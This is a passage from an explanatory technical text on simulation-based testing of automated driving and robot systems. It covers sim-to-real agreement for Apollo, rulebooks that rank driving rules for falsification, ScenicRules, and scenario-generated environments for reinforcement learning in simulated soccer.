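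In the test, Apollo turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then walks on. The Scenic program did not fix when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, or how long they hesitate. The specification, written in metric temporal logic, required the car to keep a safe distance from the pedestrian. VerifAI ran more than a thousand combinations of these three values in the simulator and computed a robustness value for each.

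A track test takes far longer to set up than a simulation, so the team could repeat only a few of these runs, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian. They picked some tests that Apollo had failed in simulation, some it had narrowly passed and some it had passed easily. Repeating only the failures would have revealed false alarms, meaning simulated failures that do not happen in reality. It would not have revealed the opposite error, in which the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*.

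### How many results carried over

When the team repeated tests that had been unsafe in simulation, 62.5% of the track runs were also unsafe. When they repeated tests that had been safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were safe. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15.

With those counts, the 95% confidence intervals run from 24% to 91% for the unsafe tests and from 68% to nearly 100% for the safe ones. The simulation results did help predict what happened on the track. If the two were unrelated, a split this favorable would occur less than one time in 100. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and several repeated the same test. All the runs also involved the same intersection, kind of encounter and car.

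Even if 93.3% of safe simulations are also safe on the track, engineers who repeat only the unsafe ones could miss most of the real failures. Suppose 1,000 simulations include 20 unsafe ones, and the percentages hold for all of them. On the track, the 20 would produce about 12 unsafe runs, and the 980 safe ones would produce about 65. This example probably exaggerates the problem, because the team deliberately included simulations that were only narrowly safe, which are the most likely to fail on the track. But it shows why engineers should also repeat some of the safe simulations there.

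### Timing, braking and perception

Small differences in timing can change a result. If the dummy starts half a second late and moves at 1.4 meters per second, it is 0.7 meters behind its simulated position. A car turning at 5 meters per second covers 2.5 meters in that half second. If the car passed or failed by 30 centimeters in simulation, the result on the track can easily be the opposite.

Braking has a similar effect. A car traveling at 5 meters per second stops in 2.1 meters if it decelerates at 6 meters per second squared, and in 3.1 meters if it decelerates at 4. Perception adds to both effects, because a car that recognizes the pedestrian later also brakes later.

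A track run mixes these causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated them with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested one driving system that used a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, and another that used separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it. Besides simulation and real driving, they tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

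| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| modular system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, the simulator produced false alarms for one system and false confidence in the other. The network had learned only from real camera images, so the simulated images may have been unfamiliar to it.

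For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the lidar software and supplied the true obstacle positions, much as Fremont and colleagues had done with the taxiing aircraft. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. Perception had caused the failures that the simulator missed. The simulated car also turned left much more tightly than the real one, in a circle with a radius of about 1 meter instead of 1.8. This error had little effect on this course, presumably because path-following software keeps correcting the steering.

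The groups are so small that a split as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would occur about one time in 13 even if simulation and reality had the same failure rate.

### Ten more situations for Apollo

Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, tested a newer version, Apollo 6.0, more widely but only in the LGSVL simulator. They wrote Scenic programs for ten situations from a report by the US road safety agency and scored each run by four rules:

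- The center of Apollo's car stays at least 5 meters from the center of any other vehicle.
- If both vehicles kept their current speed and direction, it would take at least 2 seconds for them to come that close.
- The car ends up at least 11 meters from where it started.
- Its average distance from the center of its lane is below half a meter.

Under the second rule, a car traveling at 10 meters per second must react by the time it is 25 meters behind a stopped car, since (25 − 5) / 10 = 2.

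Halton sampling, which spreads tests evenly, ran for 30 minutes on each situation. The bandit sampler, which favors ranges where earlier tests failed, ran for another 30 minutes on each. The table shows five of the ten situations.

| Situation | Distance violations, Halton | Distance violations, bandit | ε, Halton | ε, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following another car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
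| oncoming car strays toward Apollo's lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| pedestrian crosses the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| oncoming car turns left across Apollo's path | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| left turn while a pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 | 8.1 | 31.1 |

The number ε measures coverage. It is the smallest radius at which balls around the tested points fill the feature space, so lower is better. If a single feature ranges from 10 to 20 and the tests are at 10, 12 and 20, the point farthest from any test is 16, which is 4 away from both 12 and 20, so ε = 4. Computing ε exactly is slow in several dimensions, so Viswanadha and colleagues lay a grid over the space, measure the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, and refine the grid until the estimate stabilizes.

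Halton sampling had the lower ε in all eight situations for which it was computed. The measure covers only the continuous features that VerifAI chose, and it includes regions where no valid simulation exists. It also adds meters to meters per second, so its value depends on the units, and comparing ε between situations means little.

Viswanadha and colleagues conclude that the bandit sampler found hardly more violations than Halton. The exception was the straying car, where the bandit sampler found violations in 89% of runs and Halton in 39%. The very large ε in that situation suggests that the bandit sampler kept returning to one bad region. In the last situation, it found none of the violations.

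Many of the violations were not dangerous. Cars that pass each other correctly in neighboring lanes have centers about 3.5 meters apart, which breaks the 5-meter rule. In another of the ten situations, Apollo had to park between two cars, and all 103 runs broke the rule, as even a perfect driver's would. The observed behavior is more informative than the counts:

- Apollo got stuck at stop signs and did not complete its turns.
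- It ignored pedestrians even though its own display showed them, which points to a fault after detection.
- It stopped far beyond the white line at intersections.
- It drove into the car it was following.

In some runs the car barely moved because the test software failed to get a route request through to Apollo. The 11-meter rule identifies these runs. Nobody repeated the ten situations on a track, and given the result at GoMentum, they might not all appear there.

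### Finding the same situation in real recordings

The video search used to check failures of car detectors had a predecessor for still images. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, worked out how to match a Scenic program against a labeled image. In Scenic 3 syntax, one of their examples reads:

```
ego = new Car on road
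other = new Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (other in intersection)
```

An image's label lists the type, position and heading of each object. The label matches if the program could have generated it, which the algorithm checks in four steps:

1. It pairs each object in the program with an object of the same type in the label. Other objects in the image don't matter.
2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on: the ego's position, the ego's heading, the other car's position, the other car's heading.
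3. For each feature in turn, it asks a constraint solver whether the program could produce the recorded value, given the recorded values it has already checked. If the answer is no, it goes back and tries another pairing.
4. If every feature passes, it checks the `require` statements.

If the recorded car is 12 meters ahead, the search fails when it checks the other car's position. Checking one feature at a time keeps each problem small, because the solver can treat everything checked so far as a constant. This isn't always possible, for example when a program places two cars relative to one random spot on the curb. The recording doesn't contain that spot, so the solver has to consider both cars together and look for a single spot that fits them.

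A program written for simulation is often too exact for this purpose. By default, Scenic points a car exactly along the road, but real cars are nearly always off by a degree or so. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting programs for this noise, and several of their own test programs let a car's heading vary by up to 15 degrees either way.

They tested five programs on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and compared the results with the images that three people had unanimously selected by eye.

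| Situation | Images chosen by all three people | Images found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| two vehicles crossing the ego's path | 5 | 7 |
| ego driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. It also returned 20 others, including 12 correct matches that people had overlooked. The other eight were wrong because of labeling errors, such as a pedestrian recorded in the intersection who was standing on the sidewalk.

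One search took between 7 and 40 minutes, whereas a person needed about an hour for all five, so the algorithm saved labor more than time. The images also contained at most four objects. When the input doesn't specify which object is which, the number of possible pairings grows rapidly with the number of objects, and eight objects can be paired in 40,320 ways. The 2025 version for video has the same weakness. It gave correct results for 16 of its 20 test videos, but it reached a 10-second limit with eight objects. Kim and colleagues traced its mistakes to labels too, including one that switched from "turning left" to "turning right" in the middle of a car's left turn.

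Both experiments test only the search, without running a detector on the matching recordings to see whether a simulated failure recurs. The method also suits detectors better than whole driving systems, because a recording can't change when the system brakes. If the search finds no matches, engineers can still use that result to choose which situations to record.

### Agreement between simulated and real tests since 2025

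Direct evidence is still limited. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies on differences between simulated and real driving tests, including the one at GoMentum. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Far more measure how closely simulated sensor data or driving paths match real ones. Even when the match is close, the two tests can end differently, because a half-meter difference in position can determine whether the car crashes.

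Engineers at several companies reported similar doubts in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They said lighting, shadows and reflections, among other effects, are expensive or difficult to simulate, and they judged a simulator by whether it was good enough for a particular purpose.

Repeating a failure in other simulators is a cheaper check than a track test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This rule should remove many false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks. It can't reveal a failure that all three miss, and it may discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

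Track tests remain small. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. They also drove a Lincoln with Autoware on the University of Michigan's test track, but only to show that such a test is feasible. Even at the estimated crash rate, the car would need about 1,000 miles of ordinary driving on the track to have a 95% chance of at least one crash.

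## Driving rules ranked by priority: falsification with rulebooks

In Austin, Texas, a scooter rider in a bike lane fell onto the road in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into the oncoming side of the road. It avoided the rider only by breaking the rule that a car should stay in its lane. Chang and colleagues open their description of ScenicRules with this case, in which the car could not obey every rule and had to prioritize one over another.

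The specifications used to test Apollo and the taxiing aircraft could not express such a choice. Apollo's four rules, for example, had no order of importance, which a rulebook would add. Leaving the lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian would therefore have looked the same under the lane rule as leaving it for no reason.

### Rules with priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that takes a complete run, including the movements of all other road users, and returns a number. Zero means that the car followed the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule could return the number of seconds the car spent above the limit, whereas a yes-or-no rule would score one second of speeding the same as an hour.

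A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. Of any two rules, one can rank higher, both can rank equally, or the order can leave them unranked. Run x is at least as good as run y under this condition:

for every rule on which x does worse than y, x does better than y on some higher-ranked rule

Censi and colleagues apply it to four paths around an obstacle in the ego's lane, from the shortest (a) to the longest (d):

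| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d | no | yes | no |

The rulebook ranks "not blocked" highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked relative to each other. Path a is therefore the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. Path b is better than c on lane keeping but worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them, so either is acceptable under the rulebook. If an engineer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c becomes the best path, while the opposite ranking makes b the best.

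Many driving benchmarks use a weighted sum instead:

cost = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the violation of one rule and each w is its weight. With a weight of 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each second across the centerline, 101 seconds across the line add up to a larger penalty than a collision. Raising the collision weight only increases the number of seconds needed to exceed it. In a rulebook that ranks collisions higher, no amount of time across the line outweighs a collision. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only among rules of equal rank.

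Strict priority has the opposite weakness, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs the largest breach of a lower one. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed 14 people two simulated drives through the same situation. In one, the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and in the other it passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. Their rulebook ranked staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so it rated the close pass as better, but all 14 people chose the drive that strayed over the line. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from such judgments.

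### Searching for the worst violations

A search for failures reverses the order and looks for runs that violate the most important rules. Viswanadha and colleagues built this into VerifAI. Each run gets a vector of robustness values, one per rule, and lower values are worse. In their example with six rules, run 1 scores 1 on every rule, and run 2 scores (1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1). Run 2 does better on rule 3 but worse on rule 5, which outranks rule 3, so run 2 counts as worse and is more useful for guiding the search. If the two rules were unranked, neither run would count as worse.

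The bandit sampler divides each feature's range into buckets and balances those that have produced failures against those it has rarely tried. With several rules, it also needs to know which failures to learn from. It therefore keeps a list of the worst combinations of broken rules found so far, and after each run it updates the list as follows:

1. It notes which rules the run broke.
2. If this combination is new and nothing on the list outranks it, the sampler adds it, with a counter for every bucket set to zero.
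3. It deletes every combination that the new one outranks, along with its counters.
4. If the run's combination is on the list, it adds 1 to the counters of the buckets that supplied the run's values.

To choose the next test, the sampler adds up each bucket's counters over all the combinations on the list.

Suppose rule A outranks rules B and C, which are not ranked against each other. One run breaks B and the next breaks C, so both runs go on the list. A third run breaks both B and C and replaces the first two. A fourth breaks only A and replaces the third. The search now concentrates on A, but it has lost all record of where B and C failed.

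Viswanadha and colleagues tested the sampler with five cars that approach a four-way intersection together with the ego and then go straight or turn. For each car, one rule required the ego to stay at least 5 meters away from it. With the rules ranked, the search found a run that broke four of the five rules when it ran one simulation at a time, and all five when it ran simulations in parallel. Two different rankings gave the same result. Without a ranking, it found a run that broke three rules when running one simulation at a time, and four in parallel. The researchers also merged the rules into a single one that counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five. The cross-entropy sampler found no failures under this merged rule.

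The last comparison changed both the specification and the sampler. If the cross-entropy sampler learns only from failures, as it appears to do by default, it was sampling at random throughout, because it didn't learn even from runs that broke four rules. Bayesian optimization, which also uses near misses, would have been a stronger baseline for the bandit sampler. Viswanadha and colleagues don't mention repeating the searches, so the difference of one rule between ranked and unranked may be luck. The ranking had no safety meaning in this test, since hitting the first car is no worse than hitting the fifth, so any help it gave came from guiding the search.

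### Priorities that change during a run

In some situations, the right order of the rules changes during the run. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stalled car in the ego's lane. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) While the stalled car is far away, staying in the lane ranks higher, so that the ego does not cross the centerline too early. Within a set distance, avoiding the stalled car ranks higher. Once the ego has passed the car, the rule to avoid it no longer applies. The researchers call this a dynamic rulebook and treat it as a sequence of ordinary rulebooks, each applying to one segment of the run.

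Each segment has its own sampler, and the samplers take turns choosing the tests. The simulator always produces a complete run. The program then cuts the run into segments, scores each one with its own rulebook, and returns each score to that segment's sampler.

Chang, Xu and colleagues also replaced the list of worst combinations with a number, the error value. A rule with m rules ranked below it has a weight of 2ᵐ, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. Five rules in a strict order have the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a run that breaks the lower four has an error value of 15, less than the 16 for a run that breaks only the top rule. The sampler adds each run's error value to the buckets the run came from, so a worse counterexample no longer discards the information from earlier ones.

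However, the error value can impose an order on rules that the rulebook leaves unranked relative to each other. If one such rule has three others below it and another has none, the first gets a weight of 8 and the second a weight of 1.

In the segment before the stalled car, a search with the dynamic rulebook found rule violations in 31.3% of runs, compared with 5.7% for one fixed rulebook and the same sampling method. Some of this gain must come from using a sampler that works only on that segment. The new sampler also found more and worse violations than the older bandit in eight of ten segments from four scenarios. In the segment after the stalled car, the older bandit did better, finding violations in 75.3% of runs compared with the new sampler's 57.1%.

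In one of the four scenarios, a household robot has to fetch a box of documents from a bedroom while keeping its distance from a person sorting clothes there, then bring the box to the same person in the living room. Chang, Xu and colleagues consider it impossible to merge "keep away from the person" and "approach the person" into one fixed rulebook. But temporal logic can express conditions, so a rule such as "until the robot has the box, keep away from the person" would remove the conflict. The stronger argument for dynamic rulebooks is that they make the search more efficient.

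In another scenario, nobody can write the sequence of rulebooks in advance, because a traffic manager lets cars cross an intersection in order of arrival and each arrival adds new rules. For such cases, the researchers use a single sampler for the whole run and build the rulebook from what happened. In a lane-change scenario where both methods work, the single sampler found violations less often. It found them in 64.1% of runs in the first segment, compared with 73.9% for the other method, and in 36.6% compared with 51.4% in the second.

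### ScenicRules: 19 rules in seven groups

These studies used at most a handful of rules at a time. For ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues collected 19 from earlier work:

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| collisions | with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists; with vehicles |
| place on the road | stay in the drivable area, on the correct side, in the lane, and near its center |
| distance | from vulnerable road users on and off the road; from vehicles in front, on the left and on the right |
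| looking ahead | keep enough time to a collision with vulnerable road users and with vehicles; slow down visibly for a vulnerable road user ahead |
| speed and progress | obey the speed limit; reach the destination |
| comfort | limit jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), forward and backward acceleration, and sideways acceleration |

Each rule is a Python function that returns a violation score, which is positive if the run broke the rule. Collision scores are based on kinetic energy, so harder impacts score higher. A plain robustness value can fail to show how serious a violation is. For the drivable area rule, this value measures how much of the car's area is off the road, so it stays the same once the whole car has left the road, however far the car continues. Chang and colleagues therefore add the squared distance back to the road.

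There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules if some pairs may stay unranked, and nobody could justify one ordering by comparing the rules pair by pair. Chang and colleagues instead sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, which leaves 5,040 strict orders. Their default order starts with safety-critical rules, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (how predictable the ego vehicle is to others) and precautionary measures. Progress and passenger comfort come last. Engineers can reorder the groups to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress can rank above road compliance so that the ambulance may drive against traffic. For a car with weak brakes, the groups that keep it at a distance from others should move up.

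ScenicRules measures each run by its error value. In an example with four rules, avoiding collisions has a weight of 8, with three rules below it. Clearance on the right has a weight of 1, with none below it. A run that breaks both rules has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. Chang and colleagues divide this value by that of a run that breaks every rule, so the results lie between 0 and 1. The 2024 study of dynamic rulebooks cautions that such values may not be comparable between rulebooks.

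### Choosing the scenario programs

The collection has 200 programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents. A generator can write the common-situation programs from a short description of what the ego vehicle does, where the other road users are and what they do. With up to three other road users, more than a million combinations are possible, so Chang and colleagues needed a small set that represents the rest.

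Each program is encoded as a list of choices, such as "ego turns right; first car ahead, going straight; second car in the faster lane, turning left". The distance between two programs is the number of entries that differ, after matching the other road users in whichever order gives the smallest number. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly adds the program farthest from all those already chosen.

The algorithm chose 100 of the 1,616 possible programs with two other cars, and another 100 of the 3,232 programs that also have a pedestrian. Every program left out differs from some chosen one in at most two entries, but two entries are enough to describe everything about one car. An oncoming car that turns left across the ego's path and a car behind the ego that goes straight differ in only two entries, though they test quite different skills. Chang and colleagues also don't compare their choice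 with 100 programs picked at random, which might cover the space nearly as well.

The near-accident programs come from collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers condensed each report into a paragraph and gave it to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompt describes the sections of a Scenic program, lists the permitted behaviors and operators, and includes three example descriptions, each with its finished program. The model wrote each program in about 30 seconds. Most needed only small corrections by a person, typically where the report described an unusual arrangement of vehicles or complicated behavior.

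### Agreement with human judgment

Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook against people's idea of good driving, using data from Helou and colleagues. In that study, 65 people watched pairs of simulated drives through 92 traffic situations and picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. They made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, and a statistical model combined these into one preferred drive per pair.

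| Method | Agreement with the preferred drive |
|---|---|
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% |
| the same with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| rulebook of Helou and colleagues, plus a decision tree for pairs it leaves unranked | 78.4% |
| logistic regression (a learned weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| typical (median) annotator | 84.1% |

The untuned rulebook uses none of the data, yet it does about as well as the learned methods. It also rules out some of their worst choices. In one pair, the random forest and the logistic regression both rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. The 2021 rulebook rated it as worse, as did 29 of 34 annotators.

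Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 19% to differences between people. The older results only partly support this. For nearly half of the pairs, more than 90% of the annotators made the same choice, yet the 2021 rulebook with its decision tree got about 13% of these pairs wrong, which accounts for roughly a quarter of its errors. Chang and colleagues do not report this breakdown for their own rulebook.

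They also tuned the order of the groups separately for each of the 92 situations, which raised agreement to between 85% and 86%. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context. But they appear to have measured agreement on the same pairs they used for tuning. There are only about 18 pairs per situation, and with safety-critical rules fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways. If so, picking the best of the 24 orders for each situation would raise the figure even if context made no difference.

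One of their examples is still convincing. Several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle, and the default priority order favors a lane change to restore the distance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, presumably because the pedestrians had caused the violation. A rule that distinguished violations caused by the car from those caused by others would handle this case without a new priority order.

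### Why 99% is not a crash rate

Chang and colleagues ran the 227 programs in MetaDrive with two driving agents. One follows a planned path using handwritten control rules. The other is a neural network included with the simulator and trained by trial and error with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A bandit sampler chose 30 tests per program.

| Programs | Agent | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
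|---|---|---|---|
| common, cars only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| common, cars only | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| common, with a pedestrian | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| common, with a pedestrian | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| near-accident, cars only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| near-accident, cars only | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| near-accident, with vulnerable road users | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
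| near-accident, with vulnerable road users | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 |

Any run that breaks a single rule counts as a counterexample, even if the car only briefly exceeds the speed limit. The Waymo car in Austin would count too, because it left its lane. The published rules for comfort and lane centering only require values to be as low as possible, with no threshold for a violation. Chang and colleagues must have set thresholds, since otherwise every run would be a counterexample, but they don't state them. The percentages also overstate how often violations occur, because the sampler searched for failures. The study gives no collision rate.

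In common situations with cars only, PPO broke some rule far more often than the rule-based agent, but their average error values were nearly equal, so many of PPO's extra violations were probably minor. In near-accidents, the rule-based agent did much worse. Its average error value of 0.470 suggests that it often broke rules near the top, since a run that breaks only the top rule in a strict order of many rules scores about 0.5.

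Ranking the rules can separate runs that a plain count of broken rules would score equally. In two runs of one program, the ego drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In the first run, it fails to yield and hits the other car, which breaks the rules on vehicle collisions, distance in front and time to collision. In the second, it swerves and avoids the crash but leaves the drivable area, its lane and the correct side of the road. Each run breaks three rules, but the first is worse under the ranking.

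### Who sets the priorities

Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set the most important priorities, those that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. Each manufacturer would decide the rest. Their software used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. A country could start from a shared international rulebook and refine it. New rules can be added at the bottom without disturbing existing comparisons, but a new rule higher up can reverse them.

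In one experiment, changing a single priority changes which vehicle the car hits. The car is traveling at 9.5 meters per second when two vehicles appear about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, both moving toward it. Braking at the permitted 3.5 meters per second squared, it needs 12.9 meters to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. If avoiding every collision has equal priority, the planner steers the car into the opposite lane, where it hits the vehicle there, because the longer path leaves more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

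Crowd judgments can't yet settle many of these questions. The videos used by Helou and colleagues contain no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and the other road users never react to the ego vehicle. The annotators all had driving experience in North America, and people elsewhere may expect different behavior. Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a video.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. Chang and colleagues changed the definitions of a few rules and compared the results on all 1,682 pairs:

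| New wording | Pairs with a different preferred drive | Pairs in which a different rule decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | – | – | 81.0% |
| add up all clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 6 | 1 | 80.9% |
| sort vehicles into front, left and right by the ego's heading instead of its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.6% |
| require only the car's center, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side | 69 | 171 | 79.0% |

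Changing from future path to heading hardly affected the verdicts, but it changed the reason for them in 15% of the pairs. If the wording did not fit the situation, an engineer who used the name of the broken rule to find a fault would look in the wrong place. The third wording is more lenient toward cars that straddle the centerline, and it made the rulebook match human judgment less closely.

Companies already make these choices on public roads. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which ranks comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, the reverse of the ScenicRules default. Government Technology's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco Crash, Company Says* reports that a Waymo car drove against oncoming traffic for nearly two blocks, and that the company said this was to avoid a potential collision. Under a rulebook,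 that reason would justify driving on the wrong side only where returning to the correct side would have broken a higher-ranked rule. The violation score for this rule increases with time spent on the wrong side, so it would show how much of the two blocks the car could have avoided.

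## Training and testing reinforcement learning agents: simulated soccer

Chang and colleagues tested two driving agents for ScenicRules, one of which was trained with reinforcement learning. Scenario programs can also supply the situations in which such an agent trains.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over a whole run, or episode. An agent that trains in only a few fixed environments can succeed by memorizing what works in each one, and may then fail if, for example, an opponent starts a few meters to the left.

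A scenario program replaces the fixed environments with a generator. Scenic draws a new starting scene for each episode, and during the episode it draws whatever the program leaves random in the other players' behavior. Azad, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a soccer game. They treat each scenario as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an environment, which has five parts:

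| Part | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the game | simulator |
| A | the possible actions, such as a long pass or a sprint | simulator |
| ρ₀ | the distribution over starting states | Scenic program |
| p | how one state leads to the next | the simulator's physics and the behaviors in the Scenic program |
| r | the reward | simulator or a Scenic monitor |

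### One program for passing and shooting

*Google Research Football* (2019) introduced the simulator, a 3D soccer game with a set of practice scenarios. In the game's own format, the pass-and-shoot scenario lists exact coordinates, so every episode starts with the ball and the players in the same places. Azad and colleagues wrote a more general version in Scenic. In Scenic 3 syntax and with some names shortened, it reads:

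```
behavior PassOrShoot(teammate, spot):
    do Uniform(ShortPassTo(teammate), dribbleToAndShoot(spot))

behavior Midfielder():
    try:
        do HoldPosition()
    interrupt when self.owns_ball:
        do AimGoalCornerAndShoot()
    interrupt when (distance to nearestOpponentPlayer(self)) < 5:
        do dribble_evasive_zigzag()

new LeftGK
mate = new LeftAM on left_penalty_arc_region,
    facing north, with behavior Midfielder()
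ego = new LeftLM ahead of mate by Range(5, 10),
    facing toward mate,
    with behavior PassOrShoot(mate, left_penaltyBox_center)
new Ball ahead of ego by 0.1
new RightRB left of ego by Range(3, 5)
new RightGK
```

`Left` marks the agent's team and `Right` the opponents. The teammate starts at a random point in one region of the field. The ego starts 5 to 10 meters ahead of the teammate, with a defender 3 to 5 meters to the ego's left. The ego is equally likely to pass or to dribble into the penalty area and shoot. The teammate waits for the ball and then shoots at a corner of the goal. If an opponent is within 5 meters, the teammate dribbles in a zigzag instead, because the later interrupt takes precedence. That condition does not depend on the ball, so it also applies if the opponent gets close before the pass arrives.

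The goalkeepers have no behavior in the program, so the game's built-in bots control them. During training, the simulator chooses which player the agent controls based on distance to the ball, and the agent's actions replace that player's script. At each time step, the training algorithm sends the agent's action to Scenic, which adds the other players' actions, and the simulator carries them all out. Scenic then returns the new observation and the reward.

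### Thirteen mini-games

Learning to play a full match takes a lot of training. Azad and colleagues cite earlier work in which 50 million steps were not enough to solve even the easy version. Their benchmark of 32 scenarios therefore includes 13 mini-games, most of them with only a few players. Nine of the mini-games are for practicing defense, which the simulator's own 11 scenarios do not cover.

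In some mini-games, the built-in bots did not play as the researchers wanted. In one, a player near the sideline was supposed to cross the ball to one of two teammates in front of the goal, but the bots passed it around instead, so Azad and colleagues scripted the attack in 11 lines. The player runs to a random point and crosses to either teammate with equal probability, and the receiver shoots.

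The researchers trained an agent for each mini-game with PPO, the algorithm behind the ScenicRules agent. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. To keep learning stable, it gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, here 11.5%, in one update. The agent received four grids of 72 by 96 cells, marking its own team, the opponents, the ball and the player under its control. It earned +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. They repeated each training run of 5 million steps with ten random seeds.

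Each agent's score is its average goal difference. Most mini-games end when either team scores, the ball leaves the field or possession changes. An attacking agent therefore almost never concedes, so a score of 0.5 means it scores a goal in about half of its episodes. The best possible score for a defending agent is usually 0. PPO reached about 0.5 in an easy crossing exercise and learned almost nothing in a hard one.

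### Moving the players

To test generalization, Azad and colleagues changed the starting positions but kept the formations and behaviors. An agent that scored about 0.6 in the simulator's original pass-and-shoot scenario failed when they moved the same players to the opposite side of the field. Most attacking agents did noticeably worse in the changed scenarios, while several defending agents did about as well as before.

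Azad and colleagues suspect that the defenders coped better because their training scenarios had more varied starting positions. This is plausible, but attacking and defending also differ in other ways. An attack may need an exact sequence of passes, whereas a defender often only has to get in the way. Training the same attack with narrow and wide starting ranges would have been a better test of this explanation. Abdelhamid and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, provide more direct evidence for driving. They removed parts of their training method to see which ones mattered and found that varied scenarios were essential for safe behavior.

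The changed scenarios can also expose weaknesses in an agent that looks strong. The simulator comes with a trained agent that wins full matches against an easy opponent by 6.99 goals on average. Azad and colleagues put it in a match where two unmarked teammates were waiting near the opponent's goal, a situation in which a human player would pass to them. The agent's average goal difference there was only 0.1.

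They then trained the agent for another 5 million steps on a mirror image of this situation, and its score on the original rose to 0.67. Here, training on one side of the field did help on the other, perhaps because the agent had already played on both sides in full matches. Azad and colleagues don't report whether it still won full matches as easily. This would be worth checking because one of the driving networks that Luo and colleagues retrained learned to brake for pedestrians who weren't there.

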